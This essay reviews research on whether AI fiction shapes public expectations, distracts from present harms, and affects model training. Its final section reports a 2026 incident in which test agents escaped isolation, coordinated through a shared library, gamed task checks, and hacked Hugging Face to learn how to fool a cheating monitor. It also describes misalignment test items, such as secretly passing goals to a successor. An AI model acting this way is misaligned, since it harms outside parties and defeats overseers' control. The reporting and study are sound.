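The channelling claim is easier to test than the dampening claim because it concerns what people expect before a catastrophe, which researchers can measure without waiting for one. If AI stories make a takeover seem inevitable, people who know the stories well should think it more likely, or harder to avoid, than people who don't. However, it is hard to find enough people who don't know the stories to make this comparison.

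### How many people know the stories

In February 2016, interviewers for CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) asked 1,021 American adults by telephone which of several films about AI was the best. *I, Robot* came first with 27 percent, *The Terminator* came second with 18 percent, and about one in five people had seen none of the films. The poll is ten years old, and it measured exposure only roughly because it shows which film people preferred, not how many they had seen.

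The interviewers also asked whether AI devices should have an off button. Sixty-eight percent thought this was a good idea, but 15 percent thought it was pointless because the machines would turn themselves back on. Hardly anyone in 2016 had used a machine that did this, so the idea probably came from fiction. The pollsters, who later asked where people would hide from a robot army, may also have suggested it by supplying the answer choices.

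*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites another survey, in which 58 percent of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. That figure combines fiction, such as the *Terminator* films, with news bulletins and friends' posts.

If most adults have already seen many films about AI takeover, an experiment that shows some of them one more takeover story measures only the effect of that extra story. A small effect, or none, would be weak evidence of how a lifetime of such stories has shaped their expectations.

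### Which futures people believe in

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed the British public about the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in AI stories. The paper appeared more than three years before ChatGPT, so its results are now historical. Only the 85 percent of the 1,078 respondents who had heard of AI answered the questions about it. They rated how likely and how worrying each of these eight futures was on ten-point scales, and the table counts only the three scores at the relevant end of each scale.

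| What AI might do | Had heard this | Thought it likely | Were concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 13% |
| Strengthen the military | 30% | 42% | 34% |
| Replace the need for humans | 55% | 35% | 51% |
| Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 45% |
| Let us live forever | 19% | 19% | 21% |
| Make us prefer AI to human company | 20% | 18% | 51% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 30% |
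| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 38% |

The futures that more people had heard of were generally the ones that more people thought likely. The channelling claim predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that journalists write more about plausible futures than far-fetched ones. Military AI is an exception. More people thought it likely than remembered hearing about it, presumably because they could work out that armies would want smarter weapons.

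A proper test would check whether people who had heard of a future were more likely to believe in it, but the table only compares one future with another. Cave and colleagues did make one comparison between people. About 62 percent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and some plainly thought nobody could ("that shit's out of the bottle now", one said). If takeover stories made people resigned, those who had heard them should have felt more powerless, but Cave and colleagues found no connection between feeling powerless and having heard any particular story. This is only moderate evidence against the channelling claim, because the question was about personal influence. People who feel they have no influence themselves may still believe that governments could stop an AI takeover.

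When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI in their own words, 14 of the 622 answers mentioned fiction. Only two named *The Terminator*, and six named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because the question had just used its title. But a quarter of the answers described AI as robots, an idea that few people in Britain would have got from the software they used. This could be the source amnesia that Erll discusses, in which people remember an idea from a film but forget where they learned it.

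In July 2019, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries, including Australia and Nigeria. The most common view was that AI's overall effect on society could be good or bad, depending on what happens. People whom AI stories had convinced of a single outcome would not have given this answer. However, the respondents came from online panels, which do not represent the whole population in Brazil, India and Nigeria.

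Recent polls show more pessimism, mostly about work. Bobby Duffy, who co-authored a King's College London survey, said people were watching AI develop "with more fear than excitement" and worrying about jobs, particularly at entry level (Euronews, May 2026). According to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*, one in five people thought AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, as did one in three university students. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found widespread pessimism about jobs among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, along with limited knowledge of the subject. Because the researchers asked about jobs, these surveys cannot show whether people fear unemployment more than an AI takeover.

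In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI among Americans too, and a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. The films had evidently not prepared them for this pace. *The Terminator*, for example, shows what machines might do but gives viewers no useful information about when they might do it.

### The killer robot experiment

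In an experiment published in 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether science fiction affects opinion on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners who want a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to scare the public. Young and Carpenter also described the experiment for a general audience on Good Authority.

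Young and Carpenter gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, some of which featured killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons. The other half gave their views first, before being reminded of the films. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" in the question made people more hostile to them.

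Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect in the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found in an earlier survey that the label made no difference, even when she used the campaign's real name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, and that campaigners were channelling this fear rather than creating it.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more opposed if they were asked about films first. Young and Carpenter found this only among the most devoted viewers, and they suggest that people have to watch such films regularly before a passing reference to one affects their views on policy.

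Young and Carpenter could not randomly assign people to spend years watching science fiction, and people who dislike the idea of armed robots may enjoy films that match their view. But they did randomly assign the reminder, so the extra opposition among reminded fans is the study's best evidence that fiction can influence opinion. That result could still be due to chance, because researchers who divide a sample into enough groups will sometimes find an effect in one of them. Another team would need to replicate it before anyone relied on it.

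The result also doesn't fit easily with Grusin's account of Iraq, in which people who had seen scenario after scenario were supposed to give up resisting. The fans in this experiment had seen the most killer robots and were the most opposed to them. Young and Carpenter asked whether people approved of the weapons, not whether anyone could stop them, so the fans may still have thought the weapons were coming.

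When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave moral, philosophical and tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill. Source amnesia could explain some of this, but a good argument against a weapon deserves an answer wherever the person first heard it. Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers, thinks scientists use science fiction as an alibi, because blaming films for people's fear of a new technology lets them avoid discussing whether the fear is reasonable. Pintér (2026) covers her work and later studies in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, and finds that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effect on laypeople is complex and depends heavily on context.

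### Adding a picture of Skynet

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested whether pictures from AI films affect support for AI. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 American adults and gave everyone a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, others that it "could spell the end of humanity", and others both statements or neither. Independently of the text, the researchers showed people the Amazon Echo and the Siri logo, two friendly robots, the Skynet logo with a Terminator and the villainous machine from *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, or no picture. They then asked everyone whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it.

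People who read the hopeful statement supported AI slightly more than people who read the frightening one, but neither group differed significantly from people who read no statement. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they mattered in combination with the statements. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was highest (2.70) among people who saw Siri and the Echo with the hopeful statement and lowest (2.22) among people who saw Skynet and Ultron with the frightening one.

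The experiment roughly resembles reading a newspaper article about AI with a picture of the Terminator beside it. If the article is alarming, the picture may make the reader a little more hostile to AI, but it probably has little effect on its own. Grusin, who was reassured by the colours of a map, would have expected pictures to have more effect. He could fairly object that two film stills in a questionnaire are much weaker than the media he was writing about, and Bingaman and colleagues themselves recommend testing video and repeated exposure. They also measured support for AI right after people read the text, so they could not tell how long the effect lasted or whether people had come to think a takeover more likely.

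### Officials and journalists

Films could affect the future of AI without changing public opinion if they influenced the few people who make decisions about it. Those people are often science fiction fans. ICDS's *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018) says it is only a slight exaggeration, if any, to claim that all security researchers like science fiction.

According to *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, American defence officials use popular culture as a source of "rhetorical repertoires" for explaining the stakes of military AI. An official who mentions *The Terminator* may have got his policy from the film, or he may have settled the policy first and then chosen an example his audience would recognise. His speech would sound the same either way, so historians would have to find out what he had proposed before he used the comparison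 and whether he changed his plans afterwards.

Little research of this kind exists. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter notes that international relations scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data. To help fill the gap, she interviewed leading advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons and attended important campaign events.

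A film can prompt a leader to ask a question without determining what the government then does. Suppose a president watches a thriller about a computer that nearly starts a war and asks his advisers the next morning whether it could happen. Their answer depends on what they know, and any new policy depends on budgets, rival departments and plans that officials may have drafted years earlier. Historians still disagree, for example, about whether *The Day After* affected Reagan's policy as well as his mood.

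Prompting a question is still a form of influence, because advisers have limited time. A president who has just watched a film about a rogue computer will probably ask about rogue computers, so the film may determine which danger his staff investigate that week, even if it doesn't affect what they find.

Journalists also present films as predictions that have come true. In *Precog visions*, Glenhaber and Sridharan (2025) study this habit in the technology press, where articles regularly ask whether *Minority Report* (2002) "predicted the future". In the film, police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. They ask what social and political claims a publication makes when it describes a film this way. One possible claim is that the technology was bound to arrive. A reader told that a film predicted some new police software may see the software as inevitable, although a company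 chose to build it and a police force chose to buy it. This would be channelling in much the sense that Grusin describes, but only a study of readers could show whether they respond this way.

### Warnings that did not start a movement

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of human extinction have attracted attention without leading to sustained public action. They work in advocacy, want the public to demand regulation, and believe the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious wish to find that such warnings fail, though they did want to find a message that works.

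Part of their evidence comes from internet searches. Despite open letters, summits and a much-publicised statement by experts in 2023, few people searched for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues also wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. People saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling of each set. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

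People could only compare messages, so the test shows that extinction was less persuasive than jobs, but it doesn't show that extinction failed to persuade. Choosing a message in a survey is also very different from joining a campaign. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. One recent protest does fit the argument about concrete causes. Euronews reports that a proposed boycott of ChatGPT became much more popular after its maker, OpenAI, made a deal in February 2026 for the American military to use its AI.

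Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction warnings. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and they underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves faster and faster feels unrealistic. Nothing in their lives resembles a takeover, either. The researchers add that films supply familiar images of the danger but can leave audiences thinking it belongs with superhero villains. If so, the films would make a takeover harder to take seriously, which is the opposite of channelling's effect.

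Their historical examples are less convincing. They list *The Day After* among films that mobilised the public, and explain that people in 1983 could relate to nuclear war because many remembered the Second World War. But Fiske's review of the research gives little reason to think the film mobilised many people.

Surveys suggest that about 60 percent of people are concerned about losing control of AI, although the public generally considers a catastrophe unlikely. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, 30 percent thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than humans, and only 16 percent thought it unlikely. People may therefore expect somebody to build very powerful machines, as happens in nearly all the stories, without expecting the disaster at the end. This would match Grusin's account of the Iraq War.

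But people may have reached this view without stories, by reading in the business news that companies are building more powerful AI and concluding that they will continue. Neither Young and Carpenter nor Bingaman and colleagues asked whether anyone could still prevent the machines from being built, so their experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Stories in training data

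AI stories could also come true without influencing what people expect. Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to continue enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. After this stage, called pretraining, they use post-training to make the model more helpful and less likely to do harm. The pretraining text includes science fiction, film summaries and technical papers about machines that deceive people. If a model learns from this text how an AI typically behaves, it may behave that way when somebody uses it as an assistant.

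Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch on different text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and was far smaller than the best commercial systems. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI and of hostile machines such as HAL, discarding about 9 percent of the documents. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 percent of specially written documents. The documents for one model showed AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and those for the other showed AIs behaving well.

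Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one aligned with what the developers intended and one misaligned. One question is based on *AI 2027*, a takeover scenario published in 2025, in which a system called Agent-4 works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. In the question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

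| Text used for training | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the existing discussion of AI led the models to make fewer misaligned choices, so that discussion had apparently done some harm. Adding more bad examples had a small effect. Misaligned choices rose by six percentage points, to 51 percent, in the situations that the documents covered, and did not rise elsewhere. A model that picked at random would score about 50 percent, so this result is little evidence that the model preferred misaligned choices. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, including in situations that no added document had covered.

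The differences partly survived post-training. When Tice and colleagues also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with extra bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, the harm lasted through post-training.

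These results don't show that films like *The Terminator* make AI dangerous, because the added documents also included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters, and the main experiment did not measure the effect of each type separately. Tice and colleagues could not afford to train each model more than once, and the models only had to choose between two written answers, which is much simpler than acting in the world. It is still unknown whether the effect would survive the heavier post-training that leading companies now use.

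Grusin's theory does not cover this kind of channelling, because he was concerned with how media affect people's feelings. Such channelling also raises the uncomfortable possibility that a published warning could help produce the behaviour it describes. On these figures, though, developers would gain more by adding good examples than by removing frightening ones. In many of the good examples, the AI considered the harmful action before deciding against it, so these were not cheerful stories about harmless robots.

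## Evidence on whether familiar AI stories crowd out other dangers

People who complain that takeover stories crowd out other dangers usually mean known ones, such as biased hiring software or faked videos, which they fear governments and the public will neglect. But the stories might also keep people from noticing dangers that nobody has identified yet. Surveys are much worse at detecting this effect, because researchers can't ask people how worried they are about something the researchers haven't thought of.

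### Concern about present harms

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, also mentions critics in the *Washington Post* who said people worried about extinction obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the "distraction hypothesis". They tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

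In each experiment, one group read the headlines and opening lines of five articles about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read about harms that AI is already causing, a third read about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Depending on the experiment, people then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

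The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. The last column gives, roughly, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large, corrected for the study's many comparisons. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

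| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

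Only one of these changes is negative, whereas most would be if the headlines had distracted people. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by a little under half a point out of ten, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. However, half the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so the third could not have detected an effect that occurred only in Britain.

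People also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of which headlines they had read. This fits the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which warnings about jobs did better than warnings about extinction.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, since Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes also qualified the claim in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, goes further and treats the worries as adding to one another. The first experiment supports this, because the extinction headlines raised concern about present harms too. In the third experiment, the effect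 was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Like the experiments with film pictures, these could not show how years of watching films had already affected the participants. The ratings also didn't require people to choose between dangers. Someone could give extinction an 8 and both biased software and job losses a 9. Parliaments and funders do have to choose, because they have limited time and money. Public concern about bias could therefore stay the same even while the government worked only on extinction.

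### What governments and funders did

Heffernan (2024), in *Orga is not Mecha*, traces the AI industry's warnings about superintelligence to fiction and calls them a distraction from real concerns. She also calls them a psychological displacement, in which the industry fears autonomous machines to avoid facing its own responsibility for damage to society and the environment. Her title comes from the film *A.I.*, in which "orga" are living beings and "mecha" are machines. Stanley Kubrick consulted computer scientists for *2001*, a film that Heffernan thinks went on to shape their research. He consulted AI scientists again in the 1980s for *A.I.*, but this time he presented AI as a dark fairy tale about a corporation that keeps trying to turn machines into living things despite a climate crisis.

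Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not refute this, because they surveyed the public and Heffernan is writing about the industry. Someone who unconsciously avoids a subject may also sincerely rate it as important when asked about it in a questionnaire. A better test would compare companies' public statements over several years to see whether the companies that warned most about extinction disclosed less about their electricity and water use.

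*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) focuses more on policy. It compares manifestos by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the investor Marc Andreessen, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). MIRI expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop its development. Andreessen wants AI development to go as fast as possible, and DAIR concentrates on present harms to marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that each manifesto treats the future as settled unless people adopt its remedy, and argue that this leaves less room for other policies.

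If Oldenburg and Papyshev are right, takeover stories are only one of the things narrowing the debate. DAIR rejects the idea that technology develops by itself, but they think it replaces this idea with its own fatalism, in which AI always reinforces existing inequality unless communities resist. Andreessen's manifesto also shows how a film can hurt a cause unrelated to takeover. By their account, he links people who worry about inequality or ethics with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, as if those people also feared killer robots. A campaigner against biased loan software might then have to explain that she isn't warning about a robot takeover before anyone will listen to her.

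Government policy offers mixed evidence. Oldenburg and Papyshev see a focus on capability in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which applied extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, on the assumption that more computing power means more danger. But the order also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute studies catastrophic risks alongside misuse and bias. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI mainly by how people use it, and Oldenburg and Papyshev describe it as focused on present harms. They do not know how these ideas reached policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

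Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI, are more confident that talk of catastrophe is already shaping policy. They cite a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, mentioned the "risk of extinction from AI", and a Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable. But politicians can evidently resist the takeover story. The governor vetoed the bill, and von der Leyen's speech did not turn the AI Act into a law about extinction. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

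The clearest sign of crowding out comes from the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while democracy, civil rights and fairness shared the fourth. The organisers explained that other international and national bodies were already handling present harms, which is a reasonable justification only if those bodies were doing so.

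Funding records show little sign that warnings of extinction have drawn money away from work on AI's present harms. In August 2023, a few months after experts had publicly compared AI with nuclear war, the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its previous grant, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount almost quadrupled. The foundation also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced plans to spend more than $200 million on present harms. These figures are three years old, however, and the organisations might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

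### Causes missing from a list

Unlike bias and job losses, a danger that nobody has thought of has no advocates to complain when others ignore it. The most useful evidence on this problem comes from an old experiment about cars.

Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to sort the ways something can fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how much people's estimates depend on how a tree is drawn. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 cars that would not start and say how many belonged on each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

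Nothing about cars had changed, so the second group should have moved all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems". The mechanics moved only about half of them, and people who were not mechanics moved even fewer.

Suppose that mechanics with the full tree assign 40 cars to the three branches that the shorter tree omits, 10 to "all other problems" and 50 to the remaining branches. With the shorter tree, they should assign 50 to "all other problems", but on this pattern they would assign about 30. The answers have to add up to 100, so the other 20 cars go to the remaining branches, which now have 70 cars instead of 50. The mechanics overlook some of the missing causes and overestimate the ones they can see.

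The experiment showed only that people's estimates changed with the list, when they should not have. It did not compare the estimates with repair records, so those based on the full tree may have been wrong too.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people fail to adjust for what is missing. People may not think of a cause unless the list reminds them of it. They may file it under a branch that is still on the list. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow found that the first explanation, which psychologists call availability, was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that unclear categories made matters worse. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased than people who knew less, but they still did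 not adjust fully.

Someone who has learned about AI from films has a short tree, whose branches might be a machine that rebels, a machine that escapes, a villain who uses machines as weapons, and "something else". Suppose that, if shown the branches that films leave out, she would assign them 60 out of 100 imagined AI catastrophes. Without seeing them, if she adjusts as well as the mechanics did, she will add 30 of those 60 to "something else" and spread the other 30 among the film plots. A takeover will then seem more likely to her than it would have with the full list. Crowding out could therefore produce some of the effect that the channelling claim predicts, even if no film persuaded her that a takeover was inevitable.

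Nobody seems to have tried this with AI dangers, though the experiment would be cheap. The comparison with cars is imperfect because films don't present a list of categories, and most viewers also read the news. AI experts may also have less of an advantage over everyone else than mechanics do, because mechanics have repaired many cars and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe of the size that people argue about.

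People neglected the missing causes of a car breakdown, but headlines did not make them lose interest in biased software. Two differences between the studies help explain these results. Hoes and Gilardi named the present harms in their questions, which is like showing everyone the full fault tree. Their participants' ratings also did not have to add up to a fixed total, whereas the mechanics had to distribute exactly 100 cars, much as a government has to divide one budget. The null result for headlines is therefore little evidence of how people would divide a fixed sum of money among dangers, particularly if the list were incomplete.

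### Looking for the missing branches

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about what AI stories leave out. The scholars came from fields including computing, literature and education. Many of the missing stories they mentioned were about ordinary life, such as cleaning, gardening, care for elderly people and dance. They also wanted more stories about climate change, racism and other injustice. They thought such stories were scarce because sensational ones attract more attention and therefore more money.

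This is a good list of neglected subjects, but few of them are new ways for AI to go wrong. That isn't the interviewees' fault, because Chubb and colleagues asked about missing stories in general. Still, experts who are asked what is missing can only name what comes to mind, and the mechanics show how much may not come to mind.

It may be more productive to start from an everyday habit and ask how it could go badly. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) start from the habit of treating chatbots as if they had human minds and identify 21 concerns, some about what people come to believe or feel and others about social institutions. Users can trust a chatbot too much even if it doesn't want anything, so a film about a scheming machine would be poor preparation for this problem.

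Where people live also affects which possible futures they see. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither apocalyptic stories nor the usual lists of immediate harms adequately describe the dangers to poorer countries. It gives the example of misinformation in Kenya before large language models existed. If so, the two sides in the distraction debate could agree to split attention equally between their concerns and still miss much of what threatens most of the world's population.

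### Dangers that build up slowly

A slow loss of control is hard to film. A ministry might start by using AI to draft letters about welfare benefits. A few years later, the system might recommend who should get the benefits, with officials nearly always agreeing. The people who remember how to assess a claim would retire, and eventually nobody could run the ministry without the system. Yet no one would have seized the ministry, and there would have been no single event for a reporter to cover. If the same thing happened in courts, banks and armies, people might lose control of their society without any machine having rebelled.

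Familiar AI stories have not stopped academics from working on dangers that build up slowly, although they may affect how many other people take an interest. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, cite a philosophical paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, "Two types of AI existential risk: Decisive and accumulative". Its title distinguishes a catastrophe that comes as a single blow from one that builds up, a distinction most films don't make.

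Hoes and Gilardi found that survey answers about existential and immediate risks formed separate groups, and they treated the two kinds of risk as distinct. But an accumulative risk belongs to both, because it consists of present harms that add up to a disaster. Someone who rates misinformation as very worrying and extinction as unlikely might be dismissing the idea that misinformation could contribute to extinction, or might never have heard of it. The survey answers don't distinguish these two cases.

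Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases in September 2024 for papers on AI and existential or catastrophic risk, and kept 81 of the 233 results after removing duplicates and papers that did not fit. These papers often compared AI with humans or gave it human qualities, and a considerable share defined dangerous AI by consciousness, autonomy or similar traits. Few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies, even though slow dangers could develop from these without a conscious machine.

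Some of this imbalance comes from the search terms. Bareis and colleagues looked for phrases such as "rogue AI", "uncontrollable AI" and "human extinction", which a paper about civil servants forgetting how to assess benefit claims might not contain. Scholars of public administration may have studied that problem thoroughly under another name. Still, people who come to the subject through the literature on existential risk will mostly find the danger they already know from films.

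### Writing more scenarios and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to lengthen the list of imagined catastrophes. (This is Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, not Charli Carpenter, who studied killer robots.) The paper divides possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. One team would write detailed scenarios, which moves catastrophes from the first group to the second. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat.

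American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government request for data in 2024 described a car bomb in Atlanta at eleven o'clock on a Tuesday morning, containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. It gave the street corner and the wind direction, and asked insurers to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Nobody had set off such a bomb, but the insurers could work out an answer because they knew which buildings they covered downwind.

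The simplest model that Carpenter and colleagues discuss treats total losses as a sum:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, the expected loss is that rate multiplied by the length of time and the average loss. For example, a disaster that happens once in 50 years on average and costs $100 billion has an expected cost of $20 billion over ten years. Suppose another kind of disaster, which nobody has imagined, has an expected cost of $30 billion over the same period. The true total is then $50 billion. But the analysts' list has no equivalent of the mechanics' branch for "all other problems", so they will count the unimagined disaster as zero and report $20 billion.

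Adding scenarios should therefore bring the estimate closer to the truth, but it can also push the estimate too high. When people estimate the likelihood of each part of a danger separately, their estimates often add up to more than their estimate for the whole. A vivid story can also seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, which should at least stop writers from judging how likely their own stories are. They also think a detailed scenario can calm people, because it gives the underwriters specific steps to doubt. This is plausible for a scenario that depends on five separate failures, if the underwriters assess them one at a time.

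Grusin wanted the intelligence agencies to generate as many potential plots as they could, but gave them little help in choosing between them. Carpenter and colleagues also rely on imagination but add probabilities, which makes their proposal much more useful to an official with a limited budget. Those probabilities will be less reliable for AI than for the bomb in Atlanta, because physicists know how caesium spreads in the wind, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate how far an AI system would get if it tried to copy itself onto other computers.

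The method also suits sudden disasters better than slow ones. An underwriter can price the risk of a bomb because it goes off at a particular time and damages particular buildings, but a ministry that gradually loses the ability to assess benefit claims may never have a single event to insure against. Carpenter and colleagues then turn to a broader family of models, Lévy processes, which can in principle include steady losses as well as sudden ones. Someone would still have to describe those steady losses and put a figure on them, and ordinary insurance policies don't cover a country's ability to govern itself.

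Scenario writers will have seen the same films as everyone else. Carpenter and colleagues recommend analysing several categories of risk in parallel, which should stop a team from writing 30 scenarios that all resemble Skynet. Recruiting people who know how a particular institution works would also help. A retired benefits official, for example, can probably say which of her former colleagues' skills the ministry would miss first, even if she has never thought about superintelligence.

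## Real AI incidents compared with the stories

In July 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI systems they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers without permission. Writers have imagined machines that defy their makers since at least *R.U.R.* in 1921, so these incidents are a chance to compare the stories with real events. The known harm was stolen data and login details. This is far from a catastrophe, so the incidents can show only a limited amount about how people would react to one.

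The systems were agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves and can run computer commands. Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack, partly to decide what safeguards the models would need. For these tests, they left out protections included in the versions sold to customers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers between 10 and 13 July and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they left messages for one another in a software library on OpenAI's network and used the same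 library to reach the internet.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the right code for any task without doing it. But some had read a paper about the test and concluded that a scoring program would also read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scoring program worked so they could fool it.

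OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating. The agents could have handed in the code days earlier, and the attack did not raise their scores.

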